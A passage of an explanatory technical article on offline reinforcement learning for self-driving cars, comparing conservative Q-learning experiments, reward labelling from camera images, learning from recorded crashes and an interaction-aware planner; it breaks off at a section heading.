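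The general results also depend on what the recorded data covers. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of what researchers can prove about learning from limited data, lists as a known impossibility that no method can consistently improve on the behaviour policy from offline data alone without some bound on a coefficient like $C^*$. If the drivers never entered a situation that the best policy would enter, the dataset holds no information about what to do there. Jin and colleagues show that no method can eliminate the part of the error caused by missing coverage. For problems whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features, their pessimistic method comes within a limited factor of the best any method could achieve.

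*A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to this theory, concludes more bluntly that no algorithm can outperform the behaviours in the dataset without further interaction. The passage concerns data that omit the path to high reward, so it does not rule out the stitched course, because the log at the merge contains every step of that path, though never in one drive. The tutorial also reports a less obvious obstacle, which is that the number of examples required can grow as $(d/2)^H$ for $d$ features and $H$ decisions, even if the data cover all the features that describe the problem. Such coverage is typically enough in ordinary supervised learning. Ten features and 20 decisions would require about 95 trillion examples.

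These limits apply to methods that use only the log. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* allows for "structural assumptions" that carry knowledge from recorded situations to unrecorded ones. Where coverage is missing, it recommends that researchers report a range for a policy's value instead of claiming to have found a nearly optimal policy. Based on the log alone, the crash risk of the lane change could be anywhere from 0 to 1. A map of the next lane and the positions and speeds of the cars in it would narrow that range considerably.

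## Conservative Q-learning on human driving: two experiments with opposite results

Researchers have also used conservative Q-learning (CQL), the pessimistic method from the maze experiments, to train policies on recorded human driving. The results of two of their experiments seem to conflict. In one, the CQL policy collided less than a seventh as often as the best clone. In the other, the CQL policy completed 1% of its drives, even though all the drives it learned from had succeeded.

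### How CQL lowers its estimates

Training starts from the ordinary value update. Take one recorded step, in which the driver was in situation $s$, took action $a_{\text{rec}}$, earned reward $r$ and arrived in situation $s'$. The update moves the estimate $Q(s, a_{\text{rec}})$ towards the target

$$y = r + \gamma\, \bar Q(s', a'), \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s'),$$

where $\bar Q$ is a copy of the critic that changes more slowly. The next action $a'$ comes from the policy, so it may be an unrecorded one with an inflated estimate, and the error then moves back a step, as at the merge. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, proposed CQL because overestimates of this kind can make standard methods fail on fixed data.

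CQL keeps the ordinary update and adds a second term. Averaged over the recorded steps, training minimises

$$\alpha\Big(\log\sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)} - Q(s,a_{\text{rec}})\Big) + \big(Q(s,a_{\text{rec}}) - y\big)^2 .$$

The logarithm of the sum is a soft version of the highest estimate in that situation. If the critic values the recorded action at 1.0 and two unrecorded actions at 0.5 and 3.0, the sum is about 24.5 and its logarithm 3.2, so the bracket equals 2.2. Training shrinks the bracket by pushing each estimate down in proportion to its share of the sum and pushing the recorded action's estimate up by a fixed amount. The action at 3.0 has 82% of the sum and gets most of the downward push, while the one at 0.5 has 7%. The recorded action's estimate rises overall. The most inflated estimates therefore fall fastest, without any need to measure how uncertain each one is. Continuous actions are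 too numerous to add up, so training draws a small sample of them.

The weight $\alpha$ balances the two terms. When $\alpha$ is zero, only the ordinary update remains. The bracket is the standard loss for a clone that picks actions in proportion to $e^{Q}$, so a very large $\alpha$ turns CQL into a kind of behaviour cloning. How large $\alpha$ must be depends on the scale of the rewards. If a designer multiplies all rewards by 100, the squared error grows about 10,000-fold but the bracket only about 100-fold, so the same $\alpha$ has roughly a hundredth of its earlier influence.

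### Nine-second scenes from Waymo's logs

The first experiment, in *From Imitation to Optimization* (Guillen-Perez, 2025), used the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, with about 200,000 nine-second scenes. The policy receives the car's motion, the 15 nearest road users, nearby lanes and crossings, the traffic light, and ten waypoints from the path the recorded driver went on to take. It outputs an acceleration and a steering angle.

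The reward is

$$r = \tanh\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{10}\big(2\,r_{\text{route}} - 5\,p_{\text{safety}} - 3\,p_{\text{comfort}}\big)\Big).$$

The route term rewards speed along the intended path and penalizes sideways distance from it. The safety penalty starts when the time to collision with a vehicle ahead drops below 2.5 seconds, and grows with the square of the shortfall. The comfort penalty covers hard acceleration and fast turning. No term covers a crash itself or a vehicle approaching from the side. The critic mostly estimates rewards over the next few seconds, because the discount factor is 0.95 at ten steps a second. A reward two seconds ahead counts for 36% of an immediate one, and a reward five seconds ahead counts for 8%.

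Guillen-Perez then tested the policies on 1,000 unseen scenes in Waymax, a simulator Waymo built around the same dataset. It represents road users as boxes instead of raw sensor data, so the test excludes perception errors. Guillen-Perez does not specify whether the other vehicles repeated their recorded motion or reacted to the vehicle being tested.

| | Success | Collision | Off road | Goal completed |
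|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone, simple network, flat input | 5.2% | 45.8% | 32.1% | 8.9% |
| Clone, simple network, structured input | 11.5% | 39.2% | 15.6% | 14.1% |
| Clone, transformer | 17.3% | 31.1% | 0.7% | 18.9% |
| CQL, transformer | 54.4% | 4.1% | 0.0% | 53.2% |

Guillen-Perez reports in the abstract 3.2 times the best clone's success rate and a collision rate 7.4 times lower. The rates in the table give 3.1 and 7.6. By either set of figures, the gap is far too large to be luck in the choice of scenes, and the last two policies share an architecture and a dataset.

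Much of the gap, though, comes from how badly the clone drives. It collides in almost a third of nine-second scenes, which is poor even for a clone, and Guillen-Perez shows it circling in one scene with dense traffic. Its training loss also kept falling after its loss on new scenes had stopped falling as fast, a sign of overfitting. Guillen-Perez attributes CQL's advantage to being able to recover from small errors. That is plausible, since the route term makes returning to the path valuable, but the direct evidence is a side-by-side comparison in two scenes.

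The experiment has no score for the recorded humans, so it tests only the easiest of the four comparisons introduced at the start, the one against a clone trained on the same data. The humans would very probably have won the next comparison, since recorded drivers hardly ever crash and this policy collides in 41 of 1,000 short scenes.

At least 41.5% of the CQL runs neither succeeded nor collided, and none of those runs left the road. Some of the cars presumably stopped or fell behind, which would keep the collision rate low even if the policy had no skill at avoiding collisions. Guillen-Perez does not define success, but it can't require completing the goal, because CQL has more successes than completed goals.

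### Training more often on the critical moments

When most of the recorded driving is uneventful, the critic trains mostly on situations where the choice of action matters little. Guillen-Perez (2025), in *Mining the Long Tail*, tried to correct this by changing how often training samples each recorded moment. The log stays the same, so its support doesn't grow, but the critic fits the rare moments better.

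He compared three ways to find the moments that matter. The first is a hand-written score based mostly on sudden changes in the car's motion and distance from the lane centre. The second uses five small clones, each trained on a different 80% of the data, and gives higher scores to moments where their predicted actions differ. The third gives higher scores to actions that are rare in the whole log, such as emergency braking. He applied each score either to single moments or to entire scenes.

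| Sampling | Collision | Off road | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 16.0% | 29.5% | 63.5% |
| Hand-written score, moments | 8.0% | 20.5% | 74.5% |
| Hand-written score, scenes | 11.5% | 25.5% | 72.0% |
| Disagreement, moments | 5.5% | 15.0% | 81.0% |
| Disagreement, scenes | 8.5% | 22.0% | 75.0% |
| Rare actions, moments | 6.5% | 16.5% | 79.5% |
| Rare actions, scenes | 9.0% | 17.0% | 78.5% |

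All six versions beat uniform sampling, and in every comparison, choosing single moments led to fewer collisions than choosing whole scenes. The finer ranking is unreliable. Every rate is a multiple of half a percentage point, which is what 200 test scenes would produce but would be an unlikely coincidence with the 1,000 that Guillen-Perez reports. If there were 200, the two best policies had 11 and 13 collisions, which is too small a difference to show which is better.

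In the top row, plain CQL collides in 16.0% of scenes, about four times the 4.1% in the earlier paper. It also leaves the road in 29.5% of scenes, whereas the earlier policy never did. Even the best resampled policy has more collisions than the earlier plain one. Both papers have the same author and use the same algorithm, dataset and simulator, so CQL policies can evidently differ widely in how often they crash. The network, the reward and the discount factor differ between the papers, and so does $\alpha$, which was 10 in the first. In the second, $\alpha$ is 5 according to the main text and 2 according to the appendix. The main text and appendix also disagree about the learning rates, the number of training steps and whether an additional cloning term fades out or grows.

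### An hour of faultless driving

The other experiment is in *Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration* (Huang, Sheng and Chen, 2024). The paper introduces PE-RLHF, a method in which a person supervises the car while it learns in a simulator and takes over when necessary, with a rule-based driver as a second source of safe actions. CQL was one of about a dozen baselines.

The simulator, MetaDrive, generates road maps with junctions and roundabouts, and adds traffic, broken-down vehicles and cones at random. Human drivers recorded almost an hour of driving in it (about 49,000 steps) and reached the destination every time. CQL and a clone learned from this recording, then drove on 50 maps not used for training.

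| | Return | Success | Collision cost per drive | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human recordings | 388.16 | 100% | 0.03 | not given |
| CQL | 81.07 | 1% | 1.11 | 30 m |
| Clone | 0.01 | 0% | 0.20 | 8 m |
| PE-RLHF | 391.48 | 85% | 0.47 | 177 m |

The return is the total reward for a drive, and the collision cost rises by one for each time step the car is hitting something. This experiment does include a score for the demonstrators, and CQL did far worse, with 37 times their collision cost. The demonstrators drove on the training maps, so the comparison is not exact. The clone's lower collision cost is little evidence of safe driving, because the clone hardly moved.

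### Why the results differ

The two results conflict less when CQL is compared with the same reference driver, the clone, in both experiments. CQL made more progress than the clone each time. By the first paper's measure, the second experiment would be much the larger success, because CQL's return was 8,000 times the clone's. But that ratio means little when the clone travels only eight metres, and the first paper's ratio is similarly suspect because its clone crashes in 31% of scenes.

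The length of the test accounts for some of the remaining absolute difference between 54% and 1%. PE-RLHF's car covered 177 metres at about 22 kilometres an hour, which takes 29 seconds. If a policy that succeeds in 54.4% of nine-second scenes had the same chance of success in every further nine seconds, it would complete about 14% of 29-second drives. But the CQL car in MetaDrive covered 30 metres at about 21 kilometres an hour, so it typically lasted around five seconds. If it had driven as badly in Waymo's nine-second scenes, it would have failed most of them too.

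The MetaDrive roads were also harder. The Waymo scenes start where a real driver was, and the waypoints mark the route that driver safely took. In MetaDrive the car has to get round obstacles on a new map, and a rule-based driver built from standard traffic models managed only 31%, often getting stuck behind a stationary object.

A single run in the second experiment suggests that its hour of faultless driving lacked the right situations more than it lacked volume, although dataset size, at roughly 500 hours against one, is the most obvious explanation for the opposite results. In that run, a method called IWR reached 61% success with about 35,000 steps of human data. IWR is a form of cloning, but the human takes over while the learner is driving, so the recordings include the awkward positions the learner gets into. The result fits Huang and colleagues' explanation that the offline methods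 could neither generalise beyond the demonstrations nor explore.

A larger log doesn't reliably help CQL either. *AD4RL* (Lee, Eom and Kwon, 2024) compared seven learning methods on 19 datasets of about a million steps each, testing the policies in simulated motorway traffic. One dataset came from real drivers on US Highway 101 and the rest from simulated drivers of varying quality. CQL had a higher mean score than the clone on only 7 of the 19 datasets, once by less than a point. On the human data it scored 1,261 to the clone's 1,202, a difference well within the margin of error. Another pessimistic method, which restricts the policy to actions resembling the recorded ones, scored 1,502. The scores combine speed, spacing and accidents, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a safer policy, but they are a reason to doubt that CQL's large win on the Waymo data is typical.

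The effects of reward and tuning are difficult to separate. In the Waymo experiment each reward lies between −1 and 1, so with a discount of 0.95 no true value can exceed 20. In MetaDrive the car earns a reward for every metre of progress, a little for speed, and 20 for arriving. The arrival bonus alone equals the highest value possible in the Waymo experiment, so a setting of $\alpha$ that suits one experiment would be badly wrong for the other. The MetaDrive reward also has no term for collisions, which the simulator counts separately, so there is little reason to expect a policy trained on it to be safer than its demonstrators.

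Guillen-Perez reports that early CQL runs diverged, and that training became stable after work on the data, normalisation and reward. Huang and colleagues tried CQL with 50,000 and 100,000 training iterations, got similar results, and concluded that it may have reached its limit. Doubling the iterations does not test that, because the amount of pessimism is the setting most likely to be wrong. In the maze experiments, too, CQL's success depended heavily on tuning. Researchers also rarely spend as long on a baseline as on their own method, so the 1% result is weak evidence of what CQL could have done with that hour of driving.

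The roads and the missing recoveries probably explain much of the difference between the two results, and poor tuning could easily explain the rest. No one has settled this by changing each of these factors in turn with the same log and the same test.

### Attaching rewards to a log

Driving logs come without rewards, so someone has to add them. A formula is enough when the data include every road user's position and speed, as the Waymo data do. With camera recordings, a program must first identify what was dangerous in each image.

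Asodia, Dagda and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking*, built such a labeller for a car approaching a zebra crossing where a parked vehicle may hide a pedestrian. A network first assigns each pixel to one of 28 classes, such as road, vehicle or pedestrian. The program then adds up three risks: a pedestrian on the road (high), a crossing partly hidden by vehicles (medium), and a pedestrian who was visible a moment ago and has vanished (medium). If the total passes a threshold, a flag $c$ switches from 0 to 1. With $v$ for the car's speed, $d$ for the distance to the pedestrian and $\Delta v$ for the change in speed, the reward is

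$$r = \begin{cases} \mu v - \xi(\Delta v)^2 & \text{if } c = 0,\\[4pt] -\zeta\,\dfrac{v^2}{d+\epsilon} - \eta\,\mathbf{1}[d=0] - \xi(\Delta v)^2 & \text{if } c = 1. \end{cases}$$

The Greek letters are weights, except for $\epsilon$, a small constant that prevents division by zero. When the flag is off, the car is rewarded for speed. When it is on, speed near a pedestrian reduces the reward, and hitting a pedestrian reduces it more.

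On real recordings the distance comes from the pedestrian's height in the image, $d = Hf/h$, where $H$ is the person's assumed height, $f$ the camera's focal length and $h$ the height in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a figure 85 pixels high is 20 metres away if the person is 1.7 metres tall. A 1.2-metre child who appears 85 pixels high is only about 14 metres away, so a label that assumes a height of 1.7 metres would understate the danger.

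The researchers labelled 22,101 steps of simulated driving, trained three offline methods on them, and ran 100 test drives per setting. For comparison they also had a vision-language model, a network that takes images and text, rate each moment between −1 and 1. Besides CQL they used implicit Q-learning (IQL), whose critic never evaluates an unrecorded action, and BPPO, which starts from a clone and limits how far each update can move away from it. These are the results with a fully hidden crossing and heavy pedestrian traffic:

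| Method | Labels | Success | Collision | Timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | risk formula | 42% | 0% | 58% |
| CQL | vision-language model | 57% | 3% | 40% |
| IQL | risk formula | 91% | 3% | 6% |
| IQL | vision-language model | 77% | 6% | 17% |
| BPPO | risk formula | 91% | 9% | 0% |
| BPPO | vision-language model | 58% | 40% | 2% |

In the BPPO rows, the collision rate rises from 9% to 40% between the two sets of labels, although the recorded driving is identical. This is the clearest evidence that labels alone can determine how safe a policy is. CQL rarely hits anyone under either set of labels, but it often fails to finish the drive in time. The unexplained 41.5% of runs in the Waymo experiment may include similar failures. CQL also learned to avoid collisions here from fewer than half as many steps as in Huang and colleagues' experiment, though it drove on a single stretch of road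 and controlled only its speed.

Asodia and colleagues then applied the labeller to 1,315 images of real streets, recorded by the carmaker Audi, and compared its flags with those of one human annotator. The annotator marked 318 images as calling for caution, and the labeller flagged 28.9% of them. In one image it missed a pedestrian crossing in plain view, possibly because the pixels around the feet were a mixture of road and painted markings. In another it detected a pedestrian behind a road sign whom the annotator had overlooked, so not every disagreement is the labeller's mistake. But it failed to flag about 226 of the images the annotator had marked, and a policy trained on those labels would earn reward for going faster in those scenes.

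## Learning from recorded crashes: Toyota's camera-only experiment

A critic trained on careful human driving has almost no crashes to learn from. In *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025), Toyota researchers Noguchi and Yamamoto made a dataset with many crashes by recording flawed policies as they drove in a simulator. They then trained a new policy on the recordings. The new policy did no driving during training, so this is offline RL in the strict sense, although the recorded driving is simulated.

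### A simulator made from camera recordings

The policy works from camera images and the car's speed and steering angle, so the simulator has to produce images. *NeuroNCAP* (Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulator that does this with nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 recorded city drives of about 20 seconds each. A neural network learns the three-dimensional scene from the recorded images and can then render it from places the recording car never went. It can also remove vehicles or give them new paths.

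Ljungbergh and colleagues used this to stage three kinds of emergency: a stationary vehicle in the test car's lane, an oncoming vehicle that has drifted into that lane, and a vehicle crossing from the side. If the test car keeps its speed and steering, it crashes after about four seconds. The simulator removes all other moving traffic, and the staged vehicle follows a fixed path whatever the test car does.

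VAD, a planner cloned from the human driving in nuScenes, crashed in 92.5% of these runs, though it usually detected the other vehicle. A simple rule that used VAD's detections and braked for anything less than two seconds ahead crashed in 6% of the runs with a stationary vehicle, while VAD crashed in 96%. The rule crashed every time in the other two kinds of emergency. Ljungbergh and colleagues attribute VAD's crashes to the difference between these emergencies and its training data, since nuScenes contains normal driving without collisions.

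Noguchi and Yamamoto generated their data with VAD and its successor, VADv2. They added random errors to the planned paths at three noise levels (0.1, 0.2 and 0.4), and used another policy that picks its path at random. Each run started somewhere in a recorded drive and ended when the recording did, or earlier if the car hit something, left the road or left its route. With about six starting points per drive and 12 passes through the training drives, each dataset has roughly 72 runs per recording. The staged emergencies use different drives, and they describe no staged vehicles in the training data, so the policy apparently had to learn about emergencies from crashes in ordinary traffic.

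### 4,096 candidate paths and a "pseudo-expert"

The new policy is a modified VADv2 that chooses among 4,096 candidate trajectories at each step. The candidates come from sorting the human trajectories in nuScenes into 4,096 groups and taking a typical one from each. The network assigns each candidate a probability, and the critic assigns each a value.

The reward for a recorded step is

$$r = -0.1\,D(a_{\text{rec}}, a_E) - 10\cdot\mathbf{1}[\text{collision, off road or off route}],$$

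where $a_{\text{rec}}$ is the path the recorded policy chose, $a_E$ is a path derived from the human's driving, and $D$ is the mean squared distance between them. With a discount factor of 0.9, the penalty of −10 counts as −5.9 five decisions before a crash and −3.5 ten decisions before. The critic can therefore learn which situations tend to lead to crashes. The reward has no separate term for progress, but a car that stops where the human kept going loses reward through $D$.

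Noguchi and Yamamoto call $a_E$ the pseudo-expert action. To find it, a program takes the two points on the human's drive nearest to the simulated car, interpolates between the paths the human followed from those points, and picks whichever of the 4,096 candidates is closest to the result. If the human covered 20 metres in the next few seconds from the first point and 16 from the second, a car three-quarters of the way from the first to the second gets an interpolated path 17 metres long. This gives the car a sensible target even where the human never drove, such as half a metre to the side of the recorded path. But the match depends only on position. If the simulated car reaches a junction three seconds later than the human did, its target is still to drive on, even if the gap in the traffic has closed.

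Training then increases

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[A(s,a)\log\pi(a\mid s)\big] + \alpha\log\pi(a_E\mid s),$$

where $A(s,a)$ is the candidate's value minus the policy's average value in that situation. The first term makes candidates with above-average values more likely. The second pulls the policy towards the human's path, which keeps it from chasing overestimated candidates that nobody recorded. For the first fifth or so of training the policy's updates are scaled down, because the critic is still inaccurate.

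Most methods of this type clone the recorded action instead, which is a poor idea when that action led to a crash. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows why a good critic does not fully correct for this. Suppose the best steering value is 0, the recorded one is 2, and training maximises $-\lambda a^2 - (a-2)^2$, where $\lambda$ is the weight on the critic's values. The result is $a = 2/(1+\lambda)$, which never reaches 0 however large $\lambda$ is. The paper proves a general version of this and replaces some recorded actions with ones from the learned policy. Noguchi and Yamamoto replace all the recorded actions with the human's.

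*Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar arrangement on simulated indoor robots. When both the policy and the critic trained on a mixture of successful and crashed runs, the robot collided in 14.8% of tests. The rate was 12.3% with successful runs alone and 10.9% when only the critic used the crashes. The margins of error overlap, but the order of the results suggests that crashes help the critic learn what to avoid but make the policy worse if it copies them.

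### The main results

Noguchi and Yamamoto tested the policies in 137 ordinary nuScenes scenes and in 20 staged emergencies.

| Policy | Collisions, ordinary scenes | Route completed, ordinary scenes | Collisions, emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD | 67.2% | 55.8% | 83.1% |
| VADv2, cloned from human driving | 73.0% | 34.1% | 65.9% |
| VADv2, cloned from the pseudo-expert | 66.4% | 31.8% | 38.2% |
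| Offline RL, cloning the recorded actions | 69.3% | 16.0% | 17.9% |
| Offline RL with the pseudo-expert (full method) | 51.1% | 52.8% | 29.9% |

The full method learned from recordings of VAD with noise levels 0.2 and 0.4. In emergencies it crashed about a third as often as VAD without noise. (VAD's combined scores in the paper don't follow from these percentages, so one of the figures is probably a misprint.)

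VAD, however, is a different network, while VADv2 has the same architecture as the full method. VADv2's emergency collision rate is 65.9%. Cloning the pseudo-expert alone lowers the rate to 38.2%, and adding the critic lowers it to 29.9%, so more than three-quarters of the improvement came without any reward. The critic's reduction of 8.3 percentage points is equivalent to fewer than two of the 20 scenes.

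The critic seems to have helped more in ordinary traffic. The pseudo-expert clone crashed in 91 of the 137 scenes and completed 31.8% of the route, while the full method crashed in 70 and completed 52.8%.

To judge whether the new policy is safer than its data, we would need to compare it with the noisy VAD that did the recorded driving, rather than with any of these policies. Noguchi and Yamamoto don't report the noisy VAD's collision rate. Their appendix lists collision rates for each mixture of data, but these are for the policies trained on the mixture. The only figures for the recorded driving are average run lengths, which were 11.3 frames for VAD at noise level 0.2 and 7.6 for the random policy, which crashed or left the road sooner. Noise probably made VAD's driving worse, in which case the improvement over the data is larger than the table suggests. But a random swerve could also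 save VAD when it would otherwise drive straight into an obstacle.

*Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) avoids this problem in an artificial task. It blends an optimal policy with a noisy one, records the blend's behavior, and compares the offline RL policy's performance with the blend's measured performance.

### Avoiding crashes by not moving

The variant that clones its own recorded data had the lowest collision rate in the emergencies, 17.9%, but completed only 16.0% of the route in ordinary scenes. Noguchi and Yamamoto describe it as overly conservative.

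The emergencies favour a policy that stops early, because the simulator has removed the other moving traffic and nobody is behind the car. The emergency collision rate also doesn't measure whether the car makes progress.

The same policy crashed in 95 of 137 ordinary scenes, three more than VAD. The paper doesn't explain why such a cautious policy crashed so often. In these scenes, the simulator also counts contact with road edges and barriers as collisions, and the collision rate doesn't separate crashes the car caused from those it didn't. If the surrounding cars repeat their recorded motion, some may have hit the policy's car from behind. Some of the missing progress may also come from crashes that ended the run early rather than from caution.

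A car that brakes to avoid a collision can be hit from behind. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) compares a policy with and without automatic emergency braking in 150 simulated scenes. Without emergency braking, the car caused a collision in 35 scenes. With it, the car was hit from behind by another vehicle in 11 of those 35, still caused a collision in nine, and failed in other ways in six. The remaining nine went well.

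Other work on learning from failures shows a similar tradeoff. In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), further training on failures raised one policy's share of collision-free plans from 55.9% to 74.0%. But unnecessary braking also rose, to 12.8% of matched scenes without the hazard, and progress in those scenes fell. In *Look Only Where You Plan for Real-Time End-to-End Urban Driving* (2026), collisions with vehicles fell from 0.66 to 0.42 per route, but the braking problem was more persistent, and 26 of the 42 blocked routes ended with the car holding its brake even though its planned path had it moving.

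Noguchi and Yamamoto combine their results into two scores. The first multiplies the share of the ordinary route completed by the share of emergencies survived. The full method scores 37.0 and the overcautious variant 13.1. The second multiplies the two collision-free rates and leaves out progress. The overcautious variant scores 25.2 on this measure, second only to the full method's 34.3, and they acknowledge that the second score can reward excessive caution.

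### How strongly to clone and how hard to punish

The weight $\alpha$ sets how strongly the policy imitates the pseudo-expert:

| $\alpha$ | Route completed, ordinary scenes | Collisions, emergencies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.6% | 87.3% |
| 0.1 | 52.8% | 29.9% |
| 0.2 | 46.5% | 28.1% |
| 0.4 | 55.3% | 35.9% |
| 1.0 | 45.6% | 48.8% |

With no cloning term, the policy crashed more often than VAD and drove far more jerkily than any of the other versions. Recorded crashes and a penalty for crashing didn't help without something to keep the policy near sensible paths. The highest cloning weight, 1.0, probably makes the policy imitate ordinary human driving too closely, so it keeps driving even when another vehicle is about to block the lane.

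The crash penalty also worked best at an intermediate value. With $\alpha$ at 0.2, halving the penalty to −5 raised the emergency collision rate from 28.1% to 46.2%. Doubling it to −20 raised the collision rate to 37.2% and cut route completion from 46.5% to 34.5%. Noguchi and Yamamoto attribute the lower route completion to excessive caution, but caution alone is unlikely to have increased collisions. They give only one result per setting, so the increase of about nine points may reflect chance differences between training runs. It is slightly larger than the critic's whole contribution in the emergencies.

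Removing the distance term from the reward left the emergency collision rate at 33.0% but reduced route completion to 26.5%. Without that term, the policy lost little reward by stopping.

### Which bad drivers to learn from

The composition of the data changed the policy more than any setting in the reward. Noguchi and Yamamoto trained on 21 mixtures, all with $\alpha$ at 0.2 and the same number of passes through the drives. These are some of them:

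| Recorded policies | Collisions, ordinary scenes | Route completed, ordinary scenes | Collisions, emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAD, noise 0.1 | 59.6% | 36.7% | 30.6% |
| VAD, noise 0.2 | 58.4% | 40.7% | 45.0% |
| VAD, noise 0.4 | 38.7% | 70.9% | 69.4% |
| VAD, noise 0.1 and 0.2 | 55.1% | 42.3% | 28.9% |
| VAD, noise 0.2 and 0.4 | 51.1% | 46.5% | 28.1% |
| VAD, all three noise levels | 54.7% | 47.0% | 51.2% |
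| VAD, noise 0.2, and random | 35.8% | 72.0% | 74.7% |
| Random only | 45.3% | 67.0% | 74.2% |

Policies trained on data with little noise tended to stop for obstacles, while those trained on noisier data tended to keep going. In one emergency, where a parked vehicle blocked the lane, the policy trained with the full method stopped behind it, and the policy trained partly on random driving swerved around it. In a similar scene, the second policy swerved sharply into the oncoming lane.

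Noguchi and Yamamoto hypothesize that the critic learns different values from random data than from recordings with little noise. Random data contain many absurd actions, such as swerving on a straight road, so the critic gives driving straight on a high value by comparison, and the policy keeps going even when it should stop. Recordings of VAD with little noise contain the same few actions over and over, often followed by a crash, so the critic gives those actions low values and the policy tends to stop. They also found that adding data from VADv2 made policies faster. VADv2 sways from side to side, and they suggest that this has the same effect as added noise.

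The hypothesis can be right only if the critic is inaccurate. The choice in an emergency depends on whether going has a higher value than stopping, and the presence of absurd swerves would change neither value if the critic were accurate. A network that fits its data imperfectly could behave as hypothesized. Comparing the critic's values for going and stopping across the datasets would test this, but the paper doesn't include this comparison.

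Some of the results also fit it poorly. Training on data from noise levels 0.2 and 0.4 together led to fewer emergency collisions than training on either alone, although the mixture is noisier than the 0.2 data. Adding the least noisy data, at level 0.1, to that mixture raised the emergency collision rate from 28.1% to 51.2%. Noguchi and Yamamoto suggest that a good dataset combines nearly good driving with mistakes the car can recover from, which might explain the first result but not the second.

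Coverage may be another factor. In the scheduling experiments of *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality*, performance followed coverage, whether the coverage came from random choices or varied rules. *Harnessing Mixed Offline Reinforcement Learning Datasets via Trajectory Weighting* (2023) found that data with better average results helped only up to a point and then hurt, and suggests lost coverage as the reason. Coverage could explain why noisier data led to fewer crashes in ordinary scenes, but not why the same data led to more crashes in emergencies.

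Noguchi and Yamamoto's names for the two kinds of policy, "safety-focused" and "efficiency-focused", reflect how they performed in emergencies. In ordinary traffic, the safety-focused policies crashed more often than the efficiency-focused ones.

### How far the improvement goes

The full method uses the mixture and the value of $\alpha$ that had the best combined score on the test scenes, so its results probably overstate its performance somewhat. Across all 21 mixtures, the median collision rate in emergencies is 65.8%, almost the same as VADv2's 65.9% before any offline RL. Only four mixtures gave a rate below 50%.

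The improvement in ordinary scenes is much more consistent. The policies from all 21 mixtures crashed in fewer than 60% of these scenes, compared with 66.4% for the pseudo-expert clone and 67.2% for VAD. This is the better evidence that a policy can learn from recorded crashes to drive more safely than the drivers who crashed.

But those drivers set a very low standard. The humans in nuScenes drove without collisions, but the full method crashed in 70 of 137 scenes based on their drives. Noguchi and Yamamoto don't report a score for the replayed human drives, which would show how many of those crashes are due to the simulator.

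Visual artefacts in the simulator may also have helped the policy. Ljungbergh and colleagues note that these artefacts appear when objects are very close to the car. That would often happen just before a recorded crash, so the critic could learn to predict crashes from artefacts that a real camera wouldn't produce. Tests in the same simulator can't rule this out.

Results from different papers are hard to compare, even on the same emergencies. Noguchi and Yamamoto report a collision rate of 90.6% for SparseDrive, another cloned planner, while *CriticalScenes* (2026) reports 52.7%. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports a rate of 12.2% for SparseDrive after further training on artificially generated emergencies. Training a planner on emergencies may therefore work better than training it on crashes in ordinary traffic and hoping it generalises.

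Nobody can collect crashes on this scale with real cars. In *Learning from Mistakes* (2026), an expert instead takes over when the policy gets into trouble, so the data include the moments before a likely accident but not the accident. The takeover also provides an example of how to recover. Noguchi and Yamamoto had to construct such examples from drives in which the human never got into that situation.

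## When other drivers would have reacted: the interaction-constrained planner

A recorded driver brakes to let a van in from the lane on the right, and the van moves across, leaving a space in its old lane. A policy trained on this recording might prefer to keep its speed and pull into that space. Changing lanes at that speed is common in the log, so a pessimistic method would hardly penalise it. But the space opened only because the recorded driver braked, and if the car had kept its speed, the van would probably have stayed in its lane.

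In *Beyond Policy Support*, Selim, Cipriani and Johansson (2026), of the truck maker TRATON and KTH in Stockholm, call this problem interaction distribution shift. A manoeuvre may be common in the log but almost never occur there together with what the other vehicles did in this scene. Their planner, Interaction-Constrained Drive Policy (ICDP), penalises these rare combinations and learns from nuPlan's recordings of human drivers.

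### Splitting the lost support

Write $e$ for the car's own path over the next few seconds, $a$ for the paths of everyone else, and $p(e, a \mid s)$ for how often the log pairs the two in situation $s$. Training considers replacing the recorded path $e_{\text{rec}}$ with a candidate $\hat e$, while everyone else moves as recorded. The support lost in the exchange is

$$\Delta_J = \log\frac{p(e_{\text{rec}}, a_{\text{rec}} \mid s)}{p(\hat e, a_{\text{rec}} \mid s)}.$$

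Because $p(e,a \mid s) = p(e \mid s)\,p(a \mid s, e)$, this splits exactly into two parts:

$$\Delta_J = \underbrace{\log\frac{p(e_{\text{rec}} \mid s)}{p(\hat e \mid s)}}_{\Delta_E} + \underbrace{\log\frac{p(a_{\text{rec}} \mid s, e_{\text{rec}})}{p(a_{\text{rec}} \mid s, \hat e)}}_{\Delta_I}.$$

The first part, $\Delta_E$, measures how much rarer the candidate path is than the recorded one. The second, the interaction distribution shift $\Delta_I$, measures how much less often other drivers behave as they did in the recording when a car takes the candidate path rather than the recorded one.

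Suppose the log holds 100 recordings of a van in much the same position, and reduce the choice to braking or keeping speed:

| | Van pulls in | Van waits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver brakes | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Driver keeps speed | 1 | 39 | 40 |

In this recording, the driver braked and the van pulled in. Keeping speed is nearly as common as braking, so $\Delta_E = \log(60/40) = 0.41$. But the van pulled in 90% of the time when the driver braked and only 2.5% of the time when the driver kept speed, so $\Delta_I = \log(0.90/0.025) = 3.58$. A method that checks only the car's own path would measure $\Delta_E$ but not $\Delta_I$.

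### Two classifiers instead of a prediction

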